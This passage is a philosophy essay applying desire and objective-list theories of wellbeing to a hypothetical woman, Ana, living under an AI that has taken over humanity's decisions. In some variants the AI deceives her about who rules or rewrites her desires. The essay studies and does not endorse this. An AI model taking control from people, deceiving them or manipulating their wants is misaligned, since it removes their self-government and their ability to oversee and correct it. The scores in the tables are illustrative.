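In the reshaped variant, the AI changes Ana's desires to fit the world. If it removes only her hope for humanity's future, her satisfied desires rise from 61% to 70% of the total. If it also removes her desires for needed work and a say in her town, the figure reaches 100% and her net score rises from 10 to 28, though she has no more of what she originally wanted than informed Ana has.

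Reshaped Ana satisfies 100 percent of her desires, but she now has fewer of them. Her net score is still 18 points below the 46 she would score if she got everything she originally wanted. The AI could close that gap by giving her new desires, with a total strength of 18, for things it can easily supply, such as puzzles and pageants. A simple summative theorist would then have to say that the two lives are equally good for her.

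Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, raised the general problem with a fable about a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (2016 edition), Elster calls a preference adaptive if adjusting to what is possible has shaped it. If wellbeing depends only on satisfying wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does not harm him, because he doesn't want them. But he thinks they are sour only because he cannot have them, so it is hard to justify keeping them from him on the ground that he doesn't want them.

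The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum found more serious examples in India. In the desert outside Mahabubnagar, in Andhra Pradesh, she talked with severely malnourished women whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme encouraged them to question these conditions, they apparently felt no anger about them and did not consider themselves malnourished. Another woman, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion, but she did not complain or protest. Nussbaum uses these cases in *Women and Human Development* to argue that existing preferences are a poor basis for political principles. She counts the economist Amartya Sen among those who have made such distorted preferences a central topic in economic and political thought.

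Desire theorists have a fairly good answer to these examples, which is that people who do not complain may still want more than they have. Vasanti, another woman whom Nussbaum describes, put up with an abusive marriage for years because she thought abuse was part of women's lot, but she found it painful and bad the whole time. The women near Mahabubnagar were happy with the improvements once they had them, and would not have chosen to go back. Desire theorists can therefore say that these women were badly off because they lacked things they wanted, or would have wanted if they had known such things were possible.

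Reshaped Ana is a harder case because she remembers her old life and knows who rules, and we can suppose she also knows that the AI altered her. She still doesn't want the old life back. Counting her informed desires makes no difference if more information would leave her just as content.

### Looking at where desires come from

Another repair is to disregard desires that come from manipulation or from a lack of options. This excludes Ana's desires for puzzles and pageants, which the AI implanted, so her score drops from 46 back to 28. But it doesn't account for the desires that the AI removed. Her desires for health, friends and her daughter's success are as much her own as ever, and the AI satisfies all of them. To show that she has lost anything more, the theorist must also count desires that she no longer has.

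It is also hard to say why the origin of a desire should matter. Heathwood imagines someone who buys a silly gadget after watching late-night advertisements. Often the buyer stops wanting the gadget once he has it, and then it does him no good. But if he is glad when it arrives and stays glad, Heathwood thinks he is better off, however dubious the advertising was. Some people would reply that the buyer doesn't "really" want the gadget, or that wanting it goes against his true self. Heathwood thinks this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of his other desires. On that test, reshaping harms Ana most if the AI does it carelessly, for example by removing her desire for a say but leaving her strong desire that rulers answer to the people they rule. That remaining desire would still be frustrated. If a more thorough AI removed both desires, the objection would no longer apply.

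All desires have causes, and people choose few of those causes. Perhaps Ana became an engineer because her mother took her to see bridges, and cared about the council because she grew up in a town with a lively one. If desires with outside causes didn't count, hardly any would. We also can't exclude every desire that people have adapted to their options, because giving up a hopeless wish is often sensible. Elster begins his chapter with the Alcoholics Anonymous prayer for the serenity to accept what one cannot change. If informed Ana stops minding about the council after twenty years, with no help from the AI, it is unclear whether she has adapted like the fox or grown wiser.

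Excluding only desires that someone else deliberately changed would still exclude many that parents and teachers shaped, as well as those changed by the programme near Mahabubnagar. A more promising approach would distinguish giving people reasons from bypassing their judgment. The programme showed women a different way of living, which they could assess for themselves, whereas the AI altered Ana's desires directly. Some cases, such as clever advertising, are borderline, but the AI clearly bypassed Ana's judgment. It is harder to explain why satisfying an implanted desire benefits a person less. One answer is that Ana wants to form her own desires, but the AI can remove that desire too. Another is that forming one's own desires is good for people whether they want it or not, but adding this claim means the theory is no longer a pure desire theory.

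### Counting earlier desires

Counting Ana's earlier desires looks more direct. Before the AI altered her, she wanted humanity to decide its own future, and that desire is still unsatisfied even though she no longer has it. But past desires often seem not to matter. Heathwood imagines that he has wanted all his life to have rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but comes to prefer easy listening a week before it. Playing rock and roll would not be good for him. By the same reasoning, getting her council seat back would do Ana no good now that she doesn't want it.

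Some philosophers therefore count a past desire only if the person wanted it satisfied whether or not she still cared about it later. People's wishes about their burial are like this, and Ana's hope for humanity might be too. Her desire for needed work probably isn't, since few people want to keep working after they have lost interest. Counting only the hope lowers reshaped Ana's net score from 28 to 22.

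Even counting earlier desires helps only people who remember self-government. Ana's daughter may never have wanted a council seat or hoped that humanity would decide its own future. The AI need not have altered her, because she may have grown up wanting what was available. She has no earlier desire for self-government to count, and people born after her won't have one either.

Parfit argues that we should also consider the preferences a person would have had in the other lives they could have led. Suppose he would be mildly glad to have gone to a party but very glad to have stayed at home to read *King Lear*. Then reading is the better evening for him, even if he would not have regretted the party. Likewise, Ana's daughter might have had more and stronger desires in a self-governing world, and satisfied them. If her total desire satisfaction would have been 46 there and is 28 under the AI,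 she is 18 points worse off, even though she is content and nobody has tampered with her.

But the comparison depends only on how strong the satisfied desires are. If the AI raised her to be as passionate about its pageants as she would have been about governing, the 18 points would disappear. A theorist who says she has still lost something would have to appeal to more than the strength of her desires, perhaps to what she values as distinct from what she wants, or to goods that benefit her whether or not she wants them.

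## Do desires about humanity's future count toward a person's own welfare?

Ana hopes that humanity will decide its own future, and under the AI it doesn't. That may make her life worse, or it may be a misfortune for humanity that doesn't affect her own welfare. Desire theorists disagree about this because they disagree about whether all of a person's desires count toward her welfare.

### The stranger on the train

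Parfit imagines that you meet a stranger who has what seems to be a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. You never see him again, and you never find out that he later recovers. According to the unrestricted desire theory, which counts every desire, his recovery makes your life better. Parfit found this so implausible that he rejected the theory. Philosophers call this example "the stranger on the train", although Heathwood (2020) points out in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"* that the train appears only in an earlier chapter of Parfit's book.

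In this example, the stranger's recovery is well worth wanting, but it seems to be good for him and not for you. Barrett (2025), in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, contrasts this kind of desire with pointless ones, such as wanting to count blades of grass, where the doubt is whether the thing is worth wanting at all.

If every desire counts, losing collective control harms everyone who hoped that humans would keep it, in proportion to how strongly they hoped. That includes deceived Ana, who never learns of the loss. By the same reasoning, someone who distrusts human politicians and has always wanted a machine to replace them is better off once the AI takes over, even if he never hears about it.

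### Desires about one's own life

Parfit proposed counting only desires about one's own life, and called this the Success Theory. Wanting the stranger to recover is a desire about the stranger, so it doesn't count. Ana's hope is about humanity, so it seems not to count either. She might reword it as a desire to live the life of someone whose species governs itself, but Parfit would not accept this. If a man cuts his cheek while shaving, it becomes true that Confucius lived on a planet where someone later cut his cheek, yet nothing has happened to Confucius. Similarly, rewording a desire about other people doesn't make it a desire about oneself. Lukas (2010), in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, replies that Parfit's restriction leaves "about one's own life" undefined, and says he knows of no plausible definition.

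The philosopher Mark Carl Overvold suggested a more exact test in 1980. As Heathwood explains it, a desire counts only if what the person wants could not be the case at any time when she doesn't exist. A desire that humanity govern itself fails this test, because humanity could govern itself after Ana's death. A desire to take part in humanity's self-government passes, because nobody can take part without existing.

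Many people probably have both desires without distinguishing them. But a man who never votes and hates meetings may still hope that humans stay in charge. On Overvold's test, the AI's takeover doesn't frustrate any desire that counts towards his welfare, but it does harm a neighbour who wanted to do her share. The harm depends on how much she wanted to do it, so it doesn't matter that her share was one vote among billions. Ana's desire for a say in her town passes the test for the same reason as the neighbour's desire, but her hope for humanity, as she holds it, doesn't pass.

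The test lets in some desires that it should probably exclude. The desire to live at a time when humanity governs itself passes, because Ana must exist to live at any time, but this is much the same rewording that Parfit wanted to rule out. Barrett notes that a desire to do one's duty also passes, even when the duty requires great personal sacrifice.

Both limits also seem to exclude too much. Heathwood gives the example of sports fans, whose desire for their team to win can be as strong, and as important to their identity, as many of their desires about their own lives. A victory seems to be a good thing in a fan's life, even though the team achieves it. Ana might identify with humanity in much the same way.

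Ana's strongest desire, for her daughter to succeed, may not count toward her own welfare either. Parfit imagines an exile who cannot communicate with his children and wants their lives to go well. If an avalanche kills one of them without his knowledge, the Success Theory implies that this is not bad for him. But the theory does count it as bad for him if his children's lives fail partly because of mistakes he made in raising them, because he wanted to be a successful parent, and that desire is about his own life. So Ana's desire counts only if it is partly a desire to have been a good mother.

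### Aims, and for whose sake

Griffin suggested looking at the role a desire plays in a person's life. A parent might want a stranger to succeed and his own children to prosper, but only his children's prosperity is one of his "central ends", on which the success of his life depends. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon similarly thought that the chemical composition of a distant star doesn't affect most people's wellbeing, even if they have a desire about it, but could affect the wellbeing of an astronomer who has devoted her life to a theory about it.

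On this view, people lose different amounts when the AI takes over. A campaigner who spent thirty years trying to keep AI under human control has failed at the main aim of her life, while someone who signed a petition once has lost little or nothing. Ana is somewhere in between, because her work on the council was a small piece of human self-government, but she was mostly trying to run a town.

Lukas doubts that anyone can distinguish aims from other desires in a way that helps. The strength of a desire isn't enough, because he strongly wants the earth to stay in its orbit for the next few days, and that isn't one of his aims. A more promising requirement is that the person wants to bring the thing about herself and acts accordingly. But suppose you make the sick stranger's recovery your aim, encourage him, and then die while enrolling in medical school. Years later, the memory of your words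 lifts his depression, and he takes his medicine and recovers, so your aim is achieved. Lukas sees no reason why someone who thought the recovery irrelevant to your welfare in the original case should think differently here. That seems too quick, since the recovery is now partly your doing, and many people think that what a person accomplishes is part of how well her life went.

In a newer solution, Barrett argues that a desire has a target as well as an object and a strength. The target is the person for whose sake one wants the thing. A father may want his daughter to win a prize for her sake or for his own. On this view, something is good for a person to the extent that she wants it for her own sake. People usually want strangers to recover for the strangers' sake, which explains why the recovery doesn't benefit the people who wanted it. Parents often want their children to do well both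 for the children's sake and for their own, so Ana's desire about her daughter can still count at least partly toward Ana's welfare.

This gives no single answer for desires about humanity's future. Ana may want humans to stay in charge for her daughter's sake, for the sake of people not yet born, or for nobody's sake in particular, as one might want a rainforest to survive. She may also want it partly for herself, because belonging to a self-governing people is part of how she sees her life. Barrett allows for such mixed desires. If a third of Ana's hope is for her own sake, it counts toward her total with a strength of 2 instead of 6.

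The theory would be circular if wanting something for one's own sake just meant wanting it because it is good for oneself. Barrett argues that the two differ, using the example of a parent who wants a dissolute son to become a decent person for the son's sake, while admitting that this will lower the son's welfare. The example is convincing, but it doesn't make the distinction any easier to apply. Ana may be unable to say how much of her hope is for her own sake, and an outside observer would find it even harder to tell.

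The awareness requirement Heathwood proposed in his earlier work excludes the recovery of the stranger on the train only because you never hear about it. It doesn't exclude Ana's hope, because she has a belief about who rules whether she is informed or deceived. And as Barrett observes, learning of the stranger's recovery doesn't make it seem any more like a benefit to you.

### Counting everything

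Lukas thinks it is better not to limit which desires count toward a person's welfare. He wants people in the 29th century to flourish, and he accepts that he is better off if they do. He accepts that even a desire for Napoleon's favourite colour to have been blue would make him better off if it was.

Lukas makes this easier to accept in three steps. First, he points out that the supposed benefit to you is the combination of your wanting the stranger to recover and the recovery happening, not the recovery alone, and that this combination involves you. Next, he answers Kagan, who found it overwhelmingly plausible that nothing can benefit a person without changing her body or mind. Lukas distinguishes a person from her life. Being in St. Louis is not an intrinsic feature of him, but it is part of his life, and a thorough biographer would mention it, along with what he wanted and whether it happened.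 Finally, he argues that the benefit seems to be zero only because it is so small. Most of what people want concerns themselves, down to wanting an itch to stop, and a stranger gets "one measly desire" among millions.

The second step shows only that satisfying a remote desire could be a benefit, because a biographer also records many facts that are neither good nor bad for anybody. The third step depends on changing Parfit's example, in which you strongly want the stranger to recover. Lukas asks us to suppose that the desire is fairly mild and soon forgotten. Ana's hope for humanity is two-thirds as strong as her desire for good health, and she has had it for years. If it counts toward her welfare at all, it counts for a lot, so anyone who thinks it irrelevant can't be overlooking a tiny effect.

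Self-sacrifice is another problem for the unrestricted theory, and Overvold devised his condition to deal with it. Suppose Ana could restore human government by doing something that would ruin her health. This would frustrate a desire of strength 9 but satisfy two others, for humanity's future and for a say in her town, with a total strength of 11. Her net score would rise from 10 to 14. If every desire counts, she would be acting in her own interest, though most people would say that she had sacrificed herself for others. If her hope for humanity doesn't count, her score would fall from 16 to 8, which looks much more like a sacrifice.

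Mariqueo-Russell argues that desire theorists can allow for self-sacrifice because desires don't always motivate people in proportion to their strength. A person may act on the weaker of two desires and leave herself worse off. This shows that sacrifice is possible on an unrestricted theory, but it doesn't change the verdict on Ana, whose desires for self-government are together stronger than her desire for health. An unrestricted theorist has to say that her act is both generous and good for her.

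### Desires of the dead

If Ana's grandmother died twenty years before the AI took over, hoping that humans would always govern themselves, then on the unrestricted theory the takeover makes her life worse. Griffin thought such results were a reason to be suspicious of the theory. Leonardo da Vinci wanted humans to fly, but it is odd to suppose that the Wright brothers benefited him four centuries later. Lukas accepts such benefits, and he counts it in the theory's favour that a parent's life can go better if her children flourish after she dies.

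The Success Theory excludes the grandmother's hope, but not because she is dead. Parfit argues that if a parent's mistakes ruin his children's lives, it cannot matter whether this happens while he is in exile or after his death. He never finds out in either case, and death only makes this certain. So if the grandmother spent forty years building a town council she meant to last, the AI can still make her life less successful after her death by taking away the council's power. Lukas borrows a similar example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which Judy spends thirty years founding and running an institution. A month before she dies, it collapses in disgrace, and her friends hide this from her. It is at least plausible that her life went worse than she believed.

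Overvold's condition rules out harm after death, and Barrett is also inclined to think such harm is impossible, because the dead no longer have any desires. If the dead can be harmed, then on an unrestricted theory the loss of collective control would harm anyone who ever wanted humanity to rule itself permanently, including people in earlier generations. On the Success Theory it would harm a smaller group, such as the founders of parliaments and the people who campaigned for the vote, to the extent that they wanted their own work to last.

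### If nobody comes after us

Even if Ana's hope doesn't count directly, other things she wants may depend on it. In *The Afterlife*, the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) makes a claim of this kind about humanity's survival. He uses "afterlife" to mean the continued existence of other people after one's own death. In his doomsday scenario, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after you die. He expects that few people would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. So things that people will never experience matter to them.

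Scheffler also expects that people would lose interest in much of what they now do. A cancer researcher looking for a cure would have reason to lose heart, because success may be many years away and even an immediate cure would help people only for a short time. He thinks the same applies to much political activism, and to efforts to reform institutions or build infrastructure.

Part of the horror of the doomsday scenario is that one's children will die young. A second scenario, based on P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, avoids this. Everyone now alive can live a full life, but humans have become infertile. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe how people in the novel lose interest even in food, sex, art and nature. Cholbi (2015) quotes Scheffler's conclusion that without future generations, people would care less about many of the activities that now matter to them, see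 less reason to pursue them and be less convinced of their worth. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who commented on Scheffler's lectures, was sceptical and thought people might go on valuing whatever they value for its own sake. Scheffler concedes that such predictions are conjectures nobody can check.

In the test case people do come after Ana, so neither scenario applies. She can write a novel for readers not yet born, plant an avenue of oaks, or teach her daughter a song that her grandmother sang. All of these depend on successors to read the novel, walk among the oaks or sing the song, but the successors don't have to be in charge of anything.

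Other projects need successors who make decisions. When Ana drafted rules for her council, she expected later councils to apply them, argue about them and replace them when they stopped working. Under the AI, people will still live in the town but will never do any of this. Founding a political party or writing a constitution also depends on successors who make decisions. Scheffler lists reforming institutions among the projects that doomsday would undermine. The loss of collective control undermines it almost as completely, even though everyone is alive and well.

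Environmental protection is a mixed case. Someone who protects a wetland so that it will exist in two hundred years may be content if the AI preserves it, but someone who wants later generations to choose to protect it will not be. Traditions can also be mixed. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes report Scheffler's idea that people who take part in a tradition can see themselves as "custodians" of its values for the future. People can hand on a cuisine or a language under almost any ruler, but a tradition of self-government can't continue if people keep its ceremonies and no longer govern themselves.

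One could test this by changing the asteroid to an AI. Suppose you knew that thirty days after your death a benevolent AI would permanently take over every important decision, and everyone would go on living comfortably. Presumably most scientists would keep looking for a cure, though perhaps not those who expected the AI to find it first. Most parents would still save for their children. A constitutional lawyer might doubt that her work still had a purpose. If these guesses are right, most of what depends on humanity's survival would remain even without human control, and the exceptions are mainly political.

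That holds best in the informed variant. If the AI also reshapes what later generations want, Ana can't rely on successors of either kind. Her great-grandchildren could sing the family's songs, but the AI could remove their interest in singing as easily as it removed her hope.

None of this shows that a desire about humanity counts towards Ana's own welfare, since people can care deeply about things for other people's sake. But a theorist who excludes that desire has another way to count a loss to Ana. She wanted to write rules that her town would use and revise for generations, and this desire is about something she does. If she keeps it, the AI frustrates it. If she gives it up because it has become pointless, she has one fewer desire to satisfy.

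### What it does to Ana's score

The figures below are for the informed variant. The last column shows how many points Ana would gain if humans still ruled and only her desire for needed work were frustrated.

| Which desires count | Satisfied | Net score | Loss due to losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, as Lukas proposes | 28 of 46 (61%) | 10 | 22 |
| Those she has for her own sake, including a third of her hope for humanity (Barrett) | 28 of 42 (67%) | 14 | 14 |
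| All except her hope for humanity | 28 of 40 (70%) | 16 | 10 |
| All except her hope for humanity and her daughter's success (a strict Success Theory) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 6 | 10 |

If Ana's hope for humanity doesn't count, her satisfied desires rise from 61% to 70% of the total, and the loss due to the AI's rule falls by more than half. The rest of the loss comes from her council being powerless. She also reaches 70% in the reshaped variant when the AI removes this hope and nothing else. If the hope never counted, removing it neither helps nor harms her, so informed Ana and reshaped Ana are equally well off.

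## What happens to knowledge and relationships on objective-list theories?

Ana's daughter grew up under the AI and wants what it offers, so desire theorists struggle to explain what she has lost. Objective-list theorists have less trouble. If knowledge and achievement are good for people whether or not they want them, she is worse off without them, however content she is. But philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list, and some of the goods would survive AI rule much better than others.

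### Four lists

The Australian legal philosopher John Finnis lists seven basic goods: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Practical reasonableness means using one's intelligence well to decide what to do. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) describes the seven as the starting points of all practical deliberation. Finnis doesn't try to prove that they are good. *Vignettes of insight* explains that a proof would have to start from something more basic, in which case the good would not be basic.

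Parfit offered his list only as an illustration. The good things on it are moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. He also listed things that might be bad for people, including being deceived, manipulated, or deprived of liberty or dignity. The philosopher Thomas Hurka chooses pleasure, knowledge, achievement, virtue and friendship, according to a review of his book *The Best Things in Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue.

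None of these lists includes a say in humanity's future, or even in one's own town. Losing collective control therefore harms Ana only if it costs her some other good, or if it counts as one of Parfit's deprivations of liberty or dignity. (Some philosophers, such as Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, also list autonomy, which would give personal control a place of its own.)

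Because the lists differ, they can look arbitrary. Fletcher replies that every theory's explanations have to end somewhere. It isn't clear what informative answer a hedonist could give if asked why only pleasure is good for people, and a list theorist with six goods is in no worse a position. Fletcher also suggests testing a list by imagining two people whose lives contain exactly the same goods, then adding something to one of the lives. If that person now seems better off, the addition may belong on the list. If extra friendship made no difference, friendship should probably come off it. These judgments are fallible, partly because it is hard to ignore how useful a thing usually is.

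The table applies the four lists together to the test case.

| Good | In the test case | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Life and health | Preserved | The AI provides for both |
| Pleasure and happiness | Depends on the variant | Informed Ana has regrets that deceived and reshaped Ana don't |
| Beauty and play | Preserved | Ana can enjoy them whoever rules |
| Religion | Preserved | Nobody else can worship on her behalf |
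| Knowledge of science and the arts | Preserved | The AI can teach her more than she knew before |
| Knowledge of who rules and why | Depends on the variant | Deceived Ana is wrong about who rules |
| Discovery of important truths | Lost | The AI gets there first |
| Friendship and love | Preserved, perhaps reduced | Affection remains, but people need each other less |
| Being a good parent | Reduced | The AI also protects, feeds and teaches children |
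| Virtue | Preserved | Ana can still care about the right things, though she has less to do about them |
| Achievement | Reduced | The AI does every task better |
| Practical reasonableness | Reduced | Fewer decisions are hers, especially in the managed variant |
| Self-respect | Depends on the variant | Deceived Ana may keep a pride in her council that informed Ana loses |
| Not being deceived or manipulated | Depends on the variant | Only informed Ana escapes both |
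| Liberty and dignity | Reduced | She cannot remove her ruler |

Discovery is the only good that disappears entirely, and most people never had much of it. The rows taken from Parfit's list of bad things may matter more than you would expect from their number, because bad things, unlike missing goods, can bring a life below the neutral level. Of those bad things, informed Ana suffers at most the loss of liberty and dignity.

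### Knowing, understanding and discovering

Ana might be told that a certain alloy will hold up her bridge, understand why it will, or be the first person to work it out. An AI could tell her far more facts like this than any engineer has ever been told. How much that would benefit her depends on what makes knowledge valuable. Hurka (2014) notes in *Value Theory* that many philosophers put the highest value on knowledge that covers a wide range of times, places and objects and explains many other things a person knows, such as knowledge of an abstract physical law. By this standard, understanding the theory behind alloys is worth more than memorising a thousand facts about them.

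The AI can teach Ana established physics, but its own decisions may be harder to explain. If it is far more capable than any human, she may learn that a new rule is a good one without being able to follow the reasons, like a patient who knows that a drug works but not how. Most citizens of a democracy don't understand monetary policy either, but some people do, and Ana could learn it if she made the effort. Under the AI, perhaps no human could understand the policies that govern Ana.

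*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) imagines a future in which people have developed superintelligence safely and nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* describes this future as one where all the worthwhile science is finished, or what remains would take a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. Scientific discovery would end, but people could still contemplate the results and enjoy their elegance. Nearly everyone already gets nearly all their scientific knowledge from other people's discoveries, so this change would mainly affect researchers. Other people would lose smaller discoveries, like the one Ana made when she learned over three wet winters where her river floods.

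Researchers would lose achievement, among other things, and a list theorist has to be careful not to count that loss twice, once as achievement and again as knowledge. Fletcher leaves knowledge off his list for this reason. He suggests that when knowledge seems to benefit someone, she actually benefits from reaching a goal of finding something out, or from exercising a virtue such as intellectual care.

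The two views differ on how good it is to know something without having learned it. In his review *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) mentions Bostrom's suggestion that AI could edit new information and skills directly into people's brains. If Ana woke up one morning understanding quantum theory, Hurka could say that she had gained a great good. On Fletcher's view she would have gained little, because she had not achieved anything. But if she spent three years working through a proof, she would have reached her goal, even though the AI could have produced the proof in a second.

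They also disagree about deceived Ana. Metapsychology's *The Best Things in Life* reports that Hurka gives extra importance to knowing one's place in the world, and Ana is wrong about hers. Her false belief that humans govern themselves also supports hundreds of other false beliefs. She explains the new bus route by last spring's vote, and the vote by her neighbour's speech, though the three were unrelated. A false belief about the age of the universe, by contrast, hardly affects the rest of a person's life.

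Fletcher can count Ana's ignorance as a loss only if she wants to know how her town is run. She does, so she has failed at something that matters to her. A neighbour who has never wondered about it hasn't failed at anything, and he may be happier and have more self-respect than he would if he knew the truth. On Fletcher's list, the lie might be good for him, as a hedonist would also conclude. Fletcher's own test seems to count against this. If two neighbours have the same friends, pleasures and successes, but only one knows who rules, many people would say that the one who knows is better off. Fletcher could reply that they are thinking of how useful such knowledge normally is. In the test case it is useless, because nobody can remove the AI.

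Managed Ana knows who rules but may be ignorant about her own life. For example, if the AI hides that it is steering her, she won't know why she keeps meeting people who like rivers.

### Friendship when nobody needs help

In *Value Theory*, Hurka treats deep and loving relationships as combinations of other goods. They involve intense enjoyment, thorough knowledge of each other's character, goals that extend beyond oneself and over time, and virtue, because each person cares about the other's happiness and success for their own sake. Ana could have more of the first two under the AI, which gives her decades of free time with her friends. It is less clear that they would still have shared goals. She got to know two of her closest friends by arguing with them about drains at council meetings, and friends who have nothing to accomplish together may have less to talk about.

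People would also depend on each other less. Ana used to drive a friend to hospital and pay her daughter's rent, and the AI now does both. Every friendship in the test case is worse if being needed is part of what makes a relationship good. If being needed only tends to accompany good relationships, the friendships may have lost nothing.

Need may accompany good friendships without making them better. If need itself improved a friendship, Ana's friends would benefit her by falling ill. Hurka argues similarly that compassion for someone's pain is good, but less good than the pain is bad. Otherwise, having both would be no worse than having neither. So even if caring for a sick friend adds something to a friendship, a world without the sickness is better overall. But not every need is a misfortune. A child's need for her parents isn't, and many parents would say that meeting it was the best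 part of their lives.

Needing a service is different from needing a particular person. Ana's friend needed somebody to drive her to hospital, and an AI can do that. She may also have wanted Ana to sit with her there, and an AI can't take Ana's place in that. The AI's rule removes most needs for services but not the need for particular people. Whether that need can survive by itself is partly a psychological question. People often become irreplaceable to each other by being useful first, so Ana's daughter could find it harder to make close friends than Ana did, even though nothing prevents her.

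The same applies to parents. Being a good parent is one of the goods on Parfit's list, and much of it has been protecting children, providing for them and preparing them for a difficult world. In the test case the world isn't difficult. Ana's daughter could still be a loving mother, but the AI would make up for any carelessness or ignorance, so less would depend on how good a mother she was.

On Hurka's account, an AI companion would easily give a lonely person enjoyment, but the other goods of friendship depend on the companion's inner life, if it has one. Fletcher thinks friendship consists partly of positive attitudes, so if the companion has none, Ana has a pleasant pastime but no friend. If it has no happiness of its own, she can't care about its happiness either. An interview with Bostrom on the podcast Clearer Thinking covers how much it matters to us whether the partners we talk to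 are conscious. For friendship it probably matters a great deal. But even a conscious companion that was fond of Ana would be an odd friend if it belonged to the system that rules her, because it would know everything about her and she could check very little of what it told her.

### Bostrom's five defences

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is the fullest account of what could remain in people's lives once their efforts are no longer needed. The Independent reports that he describes "five rings of defence" against futility.

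The first defence is pleasure, which future technology could make far more intense than anything people feel now. The second is the texture of experience. With enhanced minds, people could find more in a painting or a forest than the best critics and naturalists do today. The third is activity for its own sake, which can be modest. Bostrom points out that a cup of tea on your 200th birthday may be worth as much as one you drank a century earlier. The fourth is artificial purpose, where people take on challenges that nobody needs them to meet, such as climbing Everest on foot when they could fly. Whether that is a real achievement is a further question. The last is social entanglement. A handmade present expresses something that a better one from a machine would not, and if your grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, only they can do it.

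Together, these defences protect most of the goods in the table. Bostrom also considers the objection that such lives would have no meaning. Hammerton explains that according to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, a meaningful life has to produce something of value, which redundant people can't do. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good things around us. Hurka's account of virtue supports him, because on that account taking pleasure in other people's knowledge and happiness is good in itself, as is working to bring them about.

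However, Bostrom assumes that we develop superintelligence safely and "govern it well", whereas in the test case nobody governs it. The first three defences hardly depend on good governance, at least in the informed variant, since tea and sunsets are the same whoever is in charge. The other two are less secure. People in Bostrom's utopia could presumably change the challenges they live by, while Ana's depend on an AI that may stop allowing them. Social entanglement requires people to keep caring about one another and about their grandmothers' wishes, and in the reshaped variant the AI could end that.

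Politics could be a source of purpose, but it is missing from the test case, where Ana can argue about a decision but the AI will make it. Astral Codex Ten complains that Bostrom barely touches on politics, although people in a utopia would still have difficult things to decide. It suggests setting aside places where no technology will rescue a climber who falls. People could then argue for years about whether to rescue a climber who changes her mind at the bottom of a crevasse, and settle the question by a vote.

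In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bayesian Investor argues that Bostrom worries too much about purpose because he is trying to satisfy the people who currently debate utopia and AI, while some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose. Objective lists may have a similar bias, since the people who write them are mostly academics and tend to rate knowledge highly.

Hammerton's main criticism, that Bostrom doesn't explain how to weigh different goods against each other, is harder to answer. Bostrom suggests that beauty and pleasure might make up for a lack of meaning, but without a way to weigh them, we can't tell whether they would be enough.

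### Adding, requiring and combining

List theorists need such an account as much as Bostrom does. Suppose we score Ana's life out of 20 on each of Hurka's five goods, so that the best life open to her scores 100. (All the figures are invented.)

| Good | Informed | Deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 16 | 18 |
| Knowledge | 12 | 6 |
| Achievement | 4 | 4 |
| Virtue | 12 | 12 |
| Friendship | 16 | 16 |
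| Total | 60 | 56 |

If we add the scores, both lives are fairly good, and the lie lowers Ana's total by 4 points because she loses more in knowledge than she gains in pleasure. With this method, a gain in one good can make up for a loss in another. An AI that couldn't give her more achievement could still raise her total by giving her more of the other goods.

A stricter theorist might require a minimum of each good. Fletcher leaves open whether some goods are necessary for a good life no matter how much a person has of the others. If a good life requires at least 5 points for achievement, Ana's life isn't good in either variant, and even the full 20 points for friendship wouldn't make it good. But a life that isn't good may still be well above the neutral level. Small children, for example, have achieved almost nothing, and nobody concludes that they would be better off not being alive.

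Parfit suggests a third possibility, that the goods have little or no value separately. A person's good may consist in having knowledge, mutual love and an awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them. On this view Ana's friendships keep their full value, because she loves her friends. The physics the AI taught her is worth little if it bores her. A pleasure with no worthwhile object is also worth little, which would weaken the first of Bostrom's defences. The view is also awkward for anyone who objects to the reshaped variant. If the AI altered Ana to make her love physics, it would have made her life better, because the theory requires her to want something worthwhile, however she came to want it.

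Philosophers also disagree about whether a life needs variety. Hurka finds some appeal both in the idea that people should balance different goods and in the idea that they should pursue one as far as they can. Ana's life is unbalanced, so it is worse according to the first idea. It might not be worse according to the second, if she devotes herself to her friends or to music. Philosophy, et cetera (2015) compares the goods to dishes on a menu. If you enjoyed your main course and have no room for dessert, you have missed something good, but you may have no reason for regret, and dessert might not have improved the meal. The comparison fits a person who never had time for politics better than it fits Ana, who had chosen to take part in politics before the AI took that away.

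Scoring each good out of 20 also involves deciding how much the goods matter relative to each other. Hurka points out that we can't strictly say one good is greater than another, because the answer depends on the units we use to measure each. In practice, he suggests, we can call a good greater if most people should usually prefer it when the two conflict. Many people would turn down an important post to stay near their family, and think they were right to. If they were, 20 points for friendship should be worth more than 20 for achievement, and Ana's life should score higher than it does in the table.

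### Goods that leave people cold

The philosopher Peter Railton thought it would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good" if what was good for her could fail to engage her in any way. A list theorist seems to hold such a conception when he tells reshaped Ana that she has lost something important and she truthfully answers that she doesn't care.

Fletcher designed his list to meet this objection. Everything on it consists partly of the person's own positive attitudes, since friendship requires affection and achievement requires an aim. An AI therefore couldn't give Ana a good life by supplying goods that she hated or ignored. The other three lists are more vulnerable to the objection because they include knowledge, which involves no such attitude. Their defenders could follow Parfit's suggestion and say that knowledge benefits people only if they want or enjoy it.

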